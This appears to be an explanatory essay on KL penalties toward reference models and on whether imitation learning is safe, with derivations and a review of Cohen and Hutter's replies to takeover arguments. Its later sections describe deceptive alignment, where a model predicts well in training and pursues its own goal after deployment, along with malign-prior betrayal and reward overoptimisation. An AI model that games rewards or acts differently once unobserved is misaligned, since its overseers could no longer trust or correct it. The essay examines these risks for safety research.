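# Bounding language model behaviour through imitation and KL penalties toward a reference model

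## Reference models, imitation and KL divergence

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and developers turn it into a chatbot or an agent by drawing words from those probabilities. One family of AI safety proposals aims to keep advanced language models close to behaviour that people already trust. In the simplest version, developers only train the model to imitate people. In the other version, they then train it for reward and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model departs from a fixed imitator. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that compares two probability distributions.

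Developers have used KL penalties on large language models since about 2019, mostly because the text tends to become incoherent without one. It is much harder to determine whether a KL penalty could restrain a system more capable than the people it imitates, and researchers disagree about it. Their disagreement depends on a few definitions and one short derivation.

### Prediction as imitation

Text reaches a language model as a string of tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text y:

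ρ(y) = ρ(y₁) · ρ(y₂ | y₁) · … · ρ(yₙ | y₁…yₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, developers train the model on a large body of existing text, adjusting its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The loss at each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so a token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. To generate text, a computer repeatedly samples a token from the model's predicted probabilities and appends it to the text so far.

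Next-token prediction is a form of behavioural cloning, a method long used in robotics and control. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes behavioural cloning as recording the action a that an expert takes in each situation s, then training a policy π to minimise the average of −log π(a|s) over the record. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so a pretrained model run by sampling is an imitator. The demonstrator, written τ here, is the source of the behaviour the model learned to predict. The model's imitation prior is the distribution over behaviour that it learns from this training.

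For a model trained on the web, the demonstrator is everyone who wrote the pages, including spammers and liars, in whatever proportions the pages contain them. Developers therefore usually narrow the demonstrator to a smaller group. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, had them write good responses, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, still uses the next-token prediction loss and changes only the demonstrator.

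### Rewards, and what maximising them does

Demonstrations are expensive, and people can often recognise a good answer that they would struggle to write. Reinforcement learning makes use of this ability. The model, now called a policy, produces an output and receives a numerical reward for it. Training then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. People can't score millions of outputs by hand, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to score them in place of human judges.

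Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. For each pair, the reward model r gives a score to the preferred response and a score to the rejected one, and its loss is

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the reward model has in effect predicted that preference with probability σ(2), or 0.88. Training pushes such probabilities up for the choices people really made.

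The learned reward model provides only a rough proxy for true quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of new labellers 69.6% of the time. That is respectable, since the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scores highest, which includes outputs that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Harder optimisation turns up more of these overrated outputs. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls.

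In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction, using as the reward the score from a classifier that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. With no penalty for departing from ordinary language, the policy produced nearly the same string of exclamation marks and repeated adverbs ("instantly easily easily easily") for every story. The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding a reward for variety made the output more varied, but it was still gibberish.

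Maximising reward can eliminate variety in a model's outputs even when the reward is correct. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if one text has the highest reward, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on that text, which they call distribution collapse. For example, a model that could write many good stories before training would write only the highest-reward one afterwards.

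### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions p and q over the same outputs,

KL(p||q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence from p to q, KL(p‖q), is the average log ratio of p's probability for an output to q's, over outputs sampled from p. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

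Take a question with two possible answers, yes and no. The reference model ρ, the fixed model from which departures count, says yes with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1. The trained policy π, the model under optimisation, has moved to 0.5 and 0.5. Then

KL(π||ρ) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

Swapping the two gives a different number:

KL(ρ||π) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

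So KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and the order of the arguments matters a good deal for safety.

Training an imitator makes KL(τ||ρ) small. The next-token loss, summed over a text y, is −log ρ(y). Its average over texts from the demonstrator equals KL(τ||ρ) plus the entropy of τ, a measure of how unpredictable τ is. The entropy doesn't depend on ρ, so lowering the average loss lowers the divergence. Because the samples come from τ, the loss increases greatly if ρ gives a low probability to something people do, but very little if ρ gives a small probability to something people never do.

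A KL penalty makes KL(π||ρ) small. This divergence is averaged over samples from the trained policy π, so it rises sharply when π produces outputs that are improbable under the reference model ρ. It rises much less when π stops producing some of the outputs that ρ produces. If ρ splits its probability evenly between two answers and π always gives one of them, KL(π||ρ) is only 0.69 nats, although KL(ρ||π) is infinite.

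Suppose a careful bookkeeper τ never deletes the ledger, and an imitator ρ deletes it with probability 1%. The imitation is very good: KL(τ||ρ) is log(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats. Now suppose a trained policy deletes the ledger every time. Its divergence from the imitator is log(1/0.01), a moderate 4.6 nats, while its divergence from the bookkeeper is infinite. A penalty based on τ would therefore rule out deletion absolutely, but developers have only the imitator, and a penalty based on ρ only discourages deletion.

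### Adding up over tokens

A language model acts one token at a time, while the quantity of interest is usually the divergence over a whole answer or a whole task. The two fit together exactly. The probability of a text is a product over tokens, so the log ratio for the text is a sum over tokens:

log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / ρ(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Averaging both sides over texts from π gives the chain rule: KL(π||ρ) for the whole text equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences, with the preceding tokens drawn from π.

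Adding a second token to the yes-or-no example shows why that last condition matters. After "yes", the two models agree. After "no", the reference model gives one continuation probability 0.9 and another 0.1, while the trained policy π reverses these probabilities, a divergence of 1.76 nats. The total is 0.511 + 0.5 × 1.76 = 1.39 nats. The second step has weight 0.5 because π generates "no" half the time, even though the reference model would generate it only one time in ten.

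Small departures therefore accumulate. A policy that differs from its reference by 0.01 nats at each token, which no reader would notice, diverges by 10 nats over a thousand tokens. A policy that matches its reference nearly everywhere but differs sharply on a handful of tokens can also reach 10 nats, so the total does not distinguish the two cases.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

The usual way to train for reward near a reference model is to maximise

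J(π) = E[r] − λ · KL(π||ρ)

where E[r] is the expected reward of outputs sampled from π. The coefficient λ sets how much reward must be on offer to justify one nat of departure. (Everything here is for a given prompt; in training, developers average over many prompts.) In practice the training code subtracts λ · log(π(y)/ρ(y)) from the reward of each sampled output, and the average of that correction is the KL term.

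This objective has an exact solution. Write both terms as one average over π:

J(π) = −λ · E[ log( π(y) / (ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)) ) ]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, and define π_opt(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z. Substituting gives

J(π) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π||π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_opt. So the best policy is

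π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's states. The derivation also shows that any policy falls short of the best possible J by exactly λ · KL(π||π_opt). For tasks with many steps, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) expresses this shortfall as an expected sum of per-step divergences from the optimal policy.

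This example uses invented numbers to apply the formula to three candidate answers to a medical question. The first is correct and plain, the second is correct and fuller, and the third is flattering nonsense that still gets a high score from the reward model.

| Answer | Probability under ρ | Proxy reward | Optimum at λ = 2 | Optimum at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 1 | 0.456 | 0.018 |
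| Fuller | 0.39 | 2 | 0.488 | 0.087 |
| Flattering nonsense | 0.01 | 5 | 0.056 | 0.895 |

At λ = 2 the factors are exp(0.5), exp(1) and exp(2.5), or 1.65, 2.72 and 12.2. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.989, 1.060 and 0.122, and dividing each product by their sum, 2.171, gives the fourth column. The policy has shifted towards the fuller answer, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08 nats. The nonsense is still rare, though more than five times as common as before. At λ = 0.5 the factor for the nonsense is exp(10), about 22,000, and the policy produces mostly nonsense. Its KL divergence from the reference is 3.8 nats, and its average proxy reward is 4.7, against 1.4 for the reference model.

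The penalty suppresses the third answer only because it is improbable under the reference model, not because it is nonsense, and a large enough reward outweighs the penalty on any output with nonzero probability under ρ. If that probability is one in a million, the log ratio is at most 13.8, so at λ = 0.5 a reward advantage of about 7 over a common output is enough to offset the penalty. An output with probability exactly zero under ρ can never appear, but language models hardly ever assign a probability of exactly zero.

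### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior belief. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and use a yes-or-no variable, "this output is optimal", as the evidence. They set the probability of "yes" given y to exp(r(y)/λ), which is a valid probability as long as rewards are never positive. Conditioning the reference model on "yes" then gives π_opt, and training with a KL penalty amounts to variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior that is too hard to compute directly.

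On this reading, the penalty has a purpose beyond repairing bad text. Korbak and colleagues go further and credit the method's success mainly to the KL term, because reward maximisation degenerates without it, while other methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning get comparable results. They also distinguish two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the same account, with the reward as the log likelihood. Korbak's own restatement, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), distinguishes between the divergence from the prior, which appears in the penalty, and the divergence to the target, which training as a whole reduces.

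The mathematics is sound, but the Bayesian vocabulary can make the result seem more trustworthy than it is, because a correct update on misleading evidence still gives a misleading result. In the medical example, the posterior at λ = 0.5 is a correct update on the false claim that flattering nonsense is excellent.

The equivalence also describes the optimal policy, which real training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate that policy in their sentiment experiment because they knew the reward function. After two million sampled continuations, their trained policy still fell well short of it, and longer training closed most of the gap.

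### Where the penalty came from

KL penalties toward a reference model predate chatbots. In KL-control, a branch of control theory, an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied this to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, kept a frozen copy as the prior policy, and trained another copy to follow rules of music theory while staying close to the frozen one. They did the same for strings that encode molecules. They combined data with rewards because training on data alone produced melodies that wandered, and the hand-written rewards were too crude to rely on alone. They also noted that adding only the prior's log probability to the reward leads to a deterministic policy, whereas the full KL term includes an entropy bonus that keeps the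 output varied.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and replaced hand-written rewards with a reward model trained on human choices. They used the KL term to keep outputs varied, to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and to supply coherence and topicality, which they had not asked the labellers to judge. In some runs they adjusted the coefficient during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value, 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. Labellers preferred the descriptive continuations of a model tuned with 5,000 human comparisons over those of the original model 86% of the time.

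In the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, in a way that still kept the policy close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned overnight to produce only such text, in fluent English, from any starting point. Staying close to the reference model kept the prose readable but did not prevent explicit content.

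Ouyang and colleagues used a sequence that later became familiar: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at every token to limit overoptimisation. Their reference model had been fine-tuned to imitate contractors, so the penalty now encouraged the model to stay close to the answers of a helpful respondent rather than to the text of novels. Labellers preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

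### Two proposals and what they might guarantee

None of this work set out to contain a dangerous system. The safety proposals take the same parts and ask more of them.

With imitation alone, developers train a model on trusted behaviour and sample from it, without ever optimising it for reward. Any assurance must come from KL(τ||ρ) being small, and this KL is averaged only over situations the demonstrators were in. Optimisation near an imitator lets the model pursue a reward, subject to a KL penalty or a KL budget, which is a hard upper limit on KL(π||ρ) over an episode or a lifetime. This gives assurance because a policy close to ρ cannot often do what ρ does extremely rarely.

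The second assurance concerns the imitator, ρ, but the policy we trust is the bookkeeper, τ. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) treats this as the central problem, and distinguishes a penalty toward a trusted policy from a penalty toward a learned approximation of one. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the divergence between the trained policy and the bookkeeper can be infinite even when the imitator has only a modest divergence from each of them. We therefore need to ask what each proposal guarantees about the finished system's behaviour, and what it assumes about the demonstrator, the imitator and the reward.

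## The case that a good imitator of people is safe

An imitator has no reward to exploit, so its safety depends on the people it imitates and on how well it has learned to imitate them. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that such a system probably would not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did gain it would let everyone die. A system that took over and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one. Training pushes the system towards behaviour that is indistinguishable from a person's. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from such a system needs to argue carefully for every step.

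The claim doesn't rule out all harm, since an imitator of people can lie, steal or write malware, as people do. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Cohen and Hutter think a sufficiently capable long-term planner could well cause extinction. They want regulators to restrict such planners and worry that the effort will stall if the same rules also burden imitators.

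"Poor imitation" also needs a measure. An imitator can occasionally do what people never do, such as delete the bookkeeper's ledger, and still have a tiny KL(τ||ρ). If the probability is one in a million, the divergence is about a millionth of a nat, too small to detect in training. The argument is therefore strong against an imitator that seizes power whenever it can, but much weaker against one that does so once in a million runs or only in situations missing from the training data. Most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer describe a process inside the imitator that would deliberately choose those occasions. None of the six had been peer-reviewed, though many people in AI safety take them seriously.

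### A planner inside the predictor

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of friendliness*, criticised the idea of an AI that only answers questions, because finding the answers would still take a powerful optimisation process. The same worry applies to imitation. Predicting a mathematician's next line may take a lot of computation, and some part of the system has to choose which possibilities to work through. Training favours choices that lead to accurate predictions, so that part may come to behave like an agent whose goal is accuracy. A capable enough agent would see that it could predict more accurately if it had more computers and control over the people whose behaviour it has to predict, so it would try to get both.

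Cohen and Hutter, who call this the attention director argument, dispute the last step. To seek control of the world, the inner agent needs some model of how its choices affect the world, and its history contains no evidence that they do. Its choices have only ever changed the course of a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out. This history fits both a narrow model, in which the choices affect only that calculation, and a wide model, in which they change the state of a physical computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. They argue that the agent will use the narrow model because it is much simpler.

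Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model takes more to specify than the detailed picture of Earth, including the computer, that a good predictor of people already needs. To choose between actions, an agent has to work out the results of actions it doesn't take, and the picture covers only what the computer really does. To find out what would follow if the computer did something else, the agent has to locate it in the picture and overwrite its state. The laws of physics don't include a rule for doing this, so the rule has to be specified separately. Some computations might affect the outside world by making the hardware malfunction, but engineers build computers to prevent this, so the agent would have no past examples to learn from.

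The reply succeeds, mainly because of Cohen and Hutter's passing remark that predicting the next action is a very short-term goal. Taking over the world can't improve a prediction that is due in a fraction of a second. The inner agent would have to care about later predictions as well, and training on recorded text gives it no reason to, because the model's outputs don't change the text that comes next. The reply's comparison of complexity is less convincing, because a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about computers and may already have a compact way to represent the machine it runs on.

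In 2023 Yudkowsky argued more briefly on Twitter that a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must contain the ability to do so itself. If controlling people helps with almost any goal, this "rational subroutine" looks dangerous.

Cohen and Hutter object that a planning subroutine has to be given a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose it plans how a person with a keyboard might get computers manufactured by sending emails and drawing on a bank account. The result is a list of keystrokes in memory, and no computers are made unless something sends the emails. The plan would carry itself out only if the available actions were "write these values into this machine's memory", and imitating a person never requires planning with those actions. They add that people plan a bit lazily, so a predictor of people does not need the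 kind of planning that consumes every resource within reach.

This is right about what follows from the ability alone. But Yudkowsky's premise still holds, and it matters for a different reason. A developer can connect the imitator's outputs to a real email account, or train it further so that its planning serves a reward, and the imitator will already have the ability.

### Whether a perfect planner is simpler than a person

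Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, starts from the same fact but worries about errors in copying. Human decisions come from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well should end up with something like that planning process, though probably not an exact copy. A person might plan only so many steps ahead, or be content with a limited amount of whatever they want, while the model infers a planner with no such limits, which would have reasons to acquire power. Krueger was tentative, and allowed that the mistakes might be harmless and that developers might restrict the model so that it can't represent planners.

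Cohen and Hutter argue that data on human behaviour could never support the hypothesis that people "do X in the best possible way". If the best way to do X involves taking over the world to make sure of it, then every ordinary human action is evidence against that hypothesis. They are answering the worry that an imitator might learn this hypothesis because learning algorithms tend to favour short descriptions, and it is shorter than "do X the way a person would".

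Suppose, using invented numbers, that the perfect planner's description is 100 bits shorter than the human one, which gives the planner prior odds of about 10³⁰ to one. Suppose also that the planner description assigns each observed action, such as booking a flight or asking a colleague for help, a thousandth of the probability that the human description assigns. Ten such actions are enough to cancel the planner's initial advantage, and a training set contains billions.

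Cohen and Hutter also consider a model that treats people as human in most contexts and as perfect planners in a few special ones. They find it needlessly cumbersome because it needs a list of exceptions. They are also unsure how anyone could build a data set of only perfectly planned actions, since people generally can't recognise such actions.

The reply is decisive against the planner that Cohen and Hutter describe, but Krueger's own example is harder to dismiss. A planner with human skill and slightly too much ambition would also book flights and ask colleagues for help, since a person of ordinary means can't take over the world, however ambitious they are. The data distinguish this planner from a normal person only to the extent that ambition shows in everyday life. The two would behave most differently in a position of great power, which the data don't cover.

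A neural network also doesn't evaluate all hypotheses at once. It might learn planning as a general explanation of human behaviour early in training and learn the human limits later, which would make it dangerous in between. This seems manageable for an imitator that learns from a fixed record, because its outputs during training don't affect anything outside training, and developers can wait until it has learned the limits before they connect it to anything.

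A 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen describes a stranger route to the same outcome. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, an imitator of human text comes to treat its own recent outputs as part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story in the usual way, with the AI taking over. Branwen thought this was plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that "people on Earth wrote this" is normally both the true explanation of the text and the better one, unless someone deliberately sets up such a story. Even then, the imitator predicts what a human author would write. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the story will describe a takeover only vaguely, without a working plan.

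That answer relies on the demonstrators' ignorance rather than their good intentions. It would be weaker if the training text came from more capable authors, such as other AI systems. It also doesn't rule out smaller disasters, since a human author knows how a villain with access to a computer would delete files.

### The demon in the prior

Paul Christiano's argument, from a 2016 blog post, is the oddest of the six, and the dispute over it is the most technical. It concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the demonstrator, weighting each by its probability given the data. In the most general version, Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, and these starting weights are called the universal prior. Programs that fail to reproduce the data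 lose their weight, so only the rest contribute to the prediction.

Some short programs compute entire universes. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules and form complex patterns. If lawful universes take so few bits to specify, agents with preferences probably evolve in some of them.

Suppose the inhabitants of one such universe realise that someone elsewhere may be running every program in order to predict something. They might want to influence that person's world, so they make their universe output the data that an important predictor is likely to see. If the output happens to match the data, their program keeps its weight in the prediction. They can then change the output when they choose, for example by replacing a human programmer's next lines with the code of an AI that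 serves them. A predictor that had come to rely on their program would produce this code as its imitation of the programmer. Cohen and Hutter call this argument the Cartesian demon, after the deceiver Descartes imagined feeding him false experiences. They note that Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the systems we will actually build.

Such a program could outweigh the true explanation by being shorter. The true explanation has to specify the laws of physics and also where the data come from, including the planet, the camera or keyboard, and the way of reading them. Christiano thought these details take enough bits to leave room for a shorter explanation. The inhabitants would copy only data that somebody uses for important decisions, which narrows the possibilities considerably.

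Cohen and Hutter answer by adding an explanation that Christiano's argument passes over.

| Explanation of the data | What the program has to specify |
|---|---|
| Earth | The physics of Earth; where on Earth the data come from |
| Sampled world | What makes a world important and open to manipulation; which such world Earth is; where on Earth the data come from |
| Broadcast | A universe in which intelligent beings evolve; their decision to broadcast data from important worlds; which such world Earth is; where on Earth the data come from |

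Every row includes the information needed to find the right camera on the right planet, so the beings gain no advantage there. Their advantage comes from concentrating on important worlds, which the sampled-world program can do directly, without any beings. That program gets the whole advantage and never turns treacherous, and Cohen and Hutter think it is much simpler than the one with the beings. Intelligence doesn't by itself lead anyone to spend resources broadcasting data to a hypothetical predictor when they could never find out whether it worked.

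The broadcast program makes the same predictions as an honest one until the moment of betrayal, so the data before then don't change their relative weights, which depend only on the programs' lengths. If the broadcast program is 20 bits longer than an honest one that fits equally well, it gets about a millionth of the total weight. If it is 20 bits shorter, it gets nearly all the weight, and the imitator predicts the betrayal and carries it out. A known theorem limits the total prediction error of Solomonoff induction over its lifetime, but it doesn't restrict when the errors occur, and one badly timed error might be enough for the betrayal to succeed.

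Christiano and Cohen had argued about those lengths in 2021, in the comments under Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. Christiano retold the story from the point of view of a civilisation that has spread through its universe. It discovers that its physics matches a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with only 22 states, and takes this as a hint that somebody may be enumerating simple programs. Being cautious, it makes the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which adds about 7 bits to the length. It then writes its message wherever a program might plausibly read its output from: in particle collisions of unprecedented energy, in star-sized clumps of matter, or in front of vast numbers of cameras.

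Cohen replied that the inhabitants can't know where their output comes from. He imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each with three equally likely settings. That makes 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which intelligence can't reduce because nothing inside the universe depends on the settings. He added that sensible agents don't commit resources to blind guesses. Each time the story requires them to, we have to assume that they choose at random instead of sensibly, which adds a few more bits.

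Christiano accepted the uncertainty but argued that it didn't matter. The inhabitants can ignore most output settings, which produce garbage, and can control many of the coherent ones at once. The honest explanation faces the same problem, since hardly any settings read off one particular camera on Earth. He thought the simplest readable signals in a universe would far more often be ones that a civilisation could write to.

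The argument has won at least one partial convert. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* comes from a former sceptic and quotes a comparison by Wei Dai. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|y) for the length when y is already available. Let our universe and the adversaries' share the laws of physics P and differ in their starting conditions. Then

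length of the real world = K(P) + K(our starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to our planet)

length of a simulated copy = K(P) + K(their starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the simulation)

The simulated copy does not obviously take longer to describe than the real world, because the adversaries and their computers develop from the starting conditions without further description. If they run a trillion simulations, each with about as much weight as the real world, the simulations together far outweigh it.

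Cohen and Hutter also reply that if the broadcast explanation really were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives. The former sceptic used to find this convincing, but changed their mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the fact that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Without that information, the data could as easily come from the inside of a star as from a robot's sensors, so it takes extra bits to explain why they come from the sensors. The broadcast hypothesis explains this in few bits, because its adversaries care only about decision makers. People already know that they are embodied thinkers and don't need this explained, so they can reasonably reject a hypothesis that the predictor accepts.

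Even so, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists many conditions for the attack to work. The adversaries' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes more bits. The adversaries need enormous computing power and a strong interest in other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival manipulators whom they can't easily model. The paper concludes that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

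*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* further objects that nobody can compute the universal prior, including beings who live inside a computable program. These beings would need to understand the prior well enough to manipulate it while lacking the power to use it. A reply to the post argues that such gaps between understanding and power are common, since algorithms for the same problem vary hugely in efficiency, and that the beings need only an algorithm more efficient than the predictor that contains them.

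The question is open for the ideal predictor because it depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down. The sampled-world explanation is a good reply, but I don't think it settles the matter, because we have only intuition to judge whether "important to a decision maker" takes a shorter program to state outright or to get from evolved beings. The argument is much weaker for a neural network. Gradient descent on a finite network doesn't run universes, and a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that a limit on running time would usually exclude even our own universe as a hypothesis. The same commenter warns that a search among fast programs could instead find one that is itself a predictor with its own goals, even without an alien civilisation.

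### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) described how such a program might survive training. Two networks could predict human behaviour equally well, though one computes what a person would do and outputs that, while the other contains an agent with almost any long-term goal of its own. This agent has worked out that it is part of a program on a computer, that training will alter it if it predicts badly, and that its outputs will affect the world after training. So it predicts well until training ends, then pursues its goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

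The two networks get the same training loss, because the loss measures only behaviour during training. This makes the argument troubling for Cohen and Hutter, since both networks are indistinguishable from a person on every example anybody checks. The 2019 paper claimed only that training might produce the deceptive network, not that this was the likelier outcome.

Cohen and Hutter first point out that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, where an agent's present behaviour brings future rewards. Those rewards could at least give the agent a reason to develop an interest in the future. Hubinger has said that the argument covers every kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter reply that computer scientists don't normally accept conclusions about one algorithm that are based on studying another.

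Another argument for safety concerns the beliefs a deceptive agent would need. Training keeps an inner agent only to the extent that it helps with the current prediction. Such an agent does not need to represent a world that continues after the next update to the network, or to identify itself with a particular program on a particular machine. Existing planning algorithms plan well without any concept of themselves. Deception would require these additional beliefs, which training does nothing to produce, so training is less likely to find a deceptive agent.

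I find this only half convincing for language models. Their training text explains how developers train and deploy language models, so a network has to represent the relevant facts to predict that text. But representing the facts is different from having an agent that applies them to itself, and Cohen and Hutter are right that nobody has shown how imitation training would produce such an agent.

Cohen and Hutter's last and most interesting reply is that the agent probably wouldn't survive training. To predict well, the deceptive network must contain a part, the subimitator, that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent only lets the subimitator's answer through, which they note is trivial. Training should therefore replace the agent with something that always passes the answer through, or put its parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions that the subimitator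 misses. The agent can't prevent this, because it has only one safe choice and so can't steer the updates. Hubinger and colleagues considered a similar outcome, which they called "internalization"; Cohen and Hutter argue that it is very likely.

A toy version makes it possible to check how strong the pressure is. Let the network give the recorded human action a probability of g · h, where h is the subimitator's probability and g, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent lets it through. Write g = σ(a), where σ is the logistic function and a is a number that the agent's parameters determine. The loss is −log(g · h), and its slope with respect to a is

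−(1 − g)

Training therefore pushes g up towards 1, as Cohen and Hutter expect, but the push is only 0.001 once g reaches 0.999, and it keeps shrinking. It also comes only from situations in the training data. The loss itself therefore does almost nothing to correct an agent that always lets the human answer through in training and would block it only on some sign that deployment has begun.

So erosion has to come from elsewhere. It could come from a general tendency of training to settle on simpler functions, or from other learning that overwrites parameters that do nothing useful. Cohen and Hutter appeal to both. They compare the awkward case, in which the agent and the subimitator share parameters, to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio clips. If the developers stop training it on audio, it gradually loses that skill as the shared parameters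 adapt to pictures. The comparison is plausible, but how much a network forgets depends on its size and on how long training continues.

Cohen and Hutter say that their argument is not conclusive and that it depends on the network's architecture. They do show that the usual case for deceptive alignment needs new premises to apply to imitation. Imitation gives an inner agent no reason to care about the future and no useful work to do, so one is less likely to appear. But their argument doesn't show that training would remove an inner agent that did appear and predicted well throughout training.

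### What people would do with unprecedented power

All six counterarguments suppose that something goes wrong with the imitation. It is also possible to accept a perfect imitation and doubt the people.

No human has ever taken control of humanity, which reflects what people have been able to do as well as what they have wanted. Many people have sought as much power as they could get, and rivals, lack of money or old age stopped them. We have no record of how anyone behaves without such limits, so an imitator without them would be predicting behaviour that nobody has observed.

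Cohen and Hutter's premise about extinction gives them a partial defence. Even a tyrant has a family and enjoys admiration, and extinction would end both. I think this makes a faithful imitator unlikely to exterminate people deliberately, however powerful it is. It doesn't protect against tyranny, which their claim doesn't cover. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worried more broadly that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme circumstances. An imitator could easily meet circumstances more extreme than any person has. For example, developers can run thousands of copies of it at once, much faster than a person thinks, and no demonstrator has ever had to decide what to do with thousands of obedient copies of themselves.

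One can argue that an imitator would never reach such a position, because people usually gain power slowly and most lose interest in getting richer well before they could threaten anyone. A faithful imitator would behave the same way, and if many imitators were in use, each would have to contend with the others. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the imitator safe largely because it is no more capable than a person, and many designs are safe if we keep them weak enough. The proposal is useful only if an imitator can also do work that people need.

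### Learning on the job

People's most valuable work often takes months, and they learn as they go. An engineer who starts a project confused about the problem may understand it better than anybody by the end. A language model whose parameters no longer change can learn only from the text in its context. If that isn't enough, an imitator of the engineer can reproduce what she knew when she started but not what she would have discovered during the project.

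A thought experiment about chess illustrates the difficulty. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose its designers had stopped at a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and had saved a copy of the program at every stage up to that point. Another network then learns to predict each copy from the earlier ones. It seems very unlikely that this network could continue the series to a rating of 3500, far beyond any human player, without further training or games. The saved copies show that the program improved, but they don't contain the discoveries it would need to improve further.

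The obvious remedy is to let the imitator keep updating its parameters as it works. Whether it remains an imitator then depends on what the updates optimize for. If a network that learned Pac-Man from players who never ate the ghosts goes on learning with the score as its reward, it will soon start eating them. After enough such learning, it no longer imitates those players, and the argument from good imitation no longer applies. The same is true of chatbots that developers first train on human text and then train for reward, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

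One way to preserve the argument is to keep imitation as the only objective and apply it over longer stretches of time. People learn, so a sufficiently faithful imitator would also learn, and in the same way. It could run experiments and take notes, as a person would. With as many practice games of chess as AlphaZero had, it might even play as well, without ever training on the results. Language models trained only to predict text already learn some things from their context, and this proposal needs them to do the same over weeks or months.

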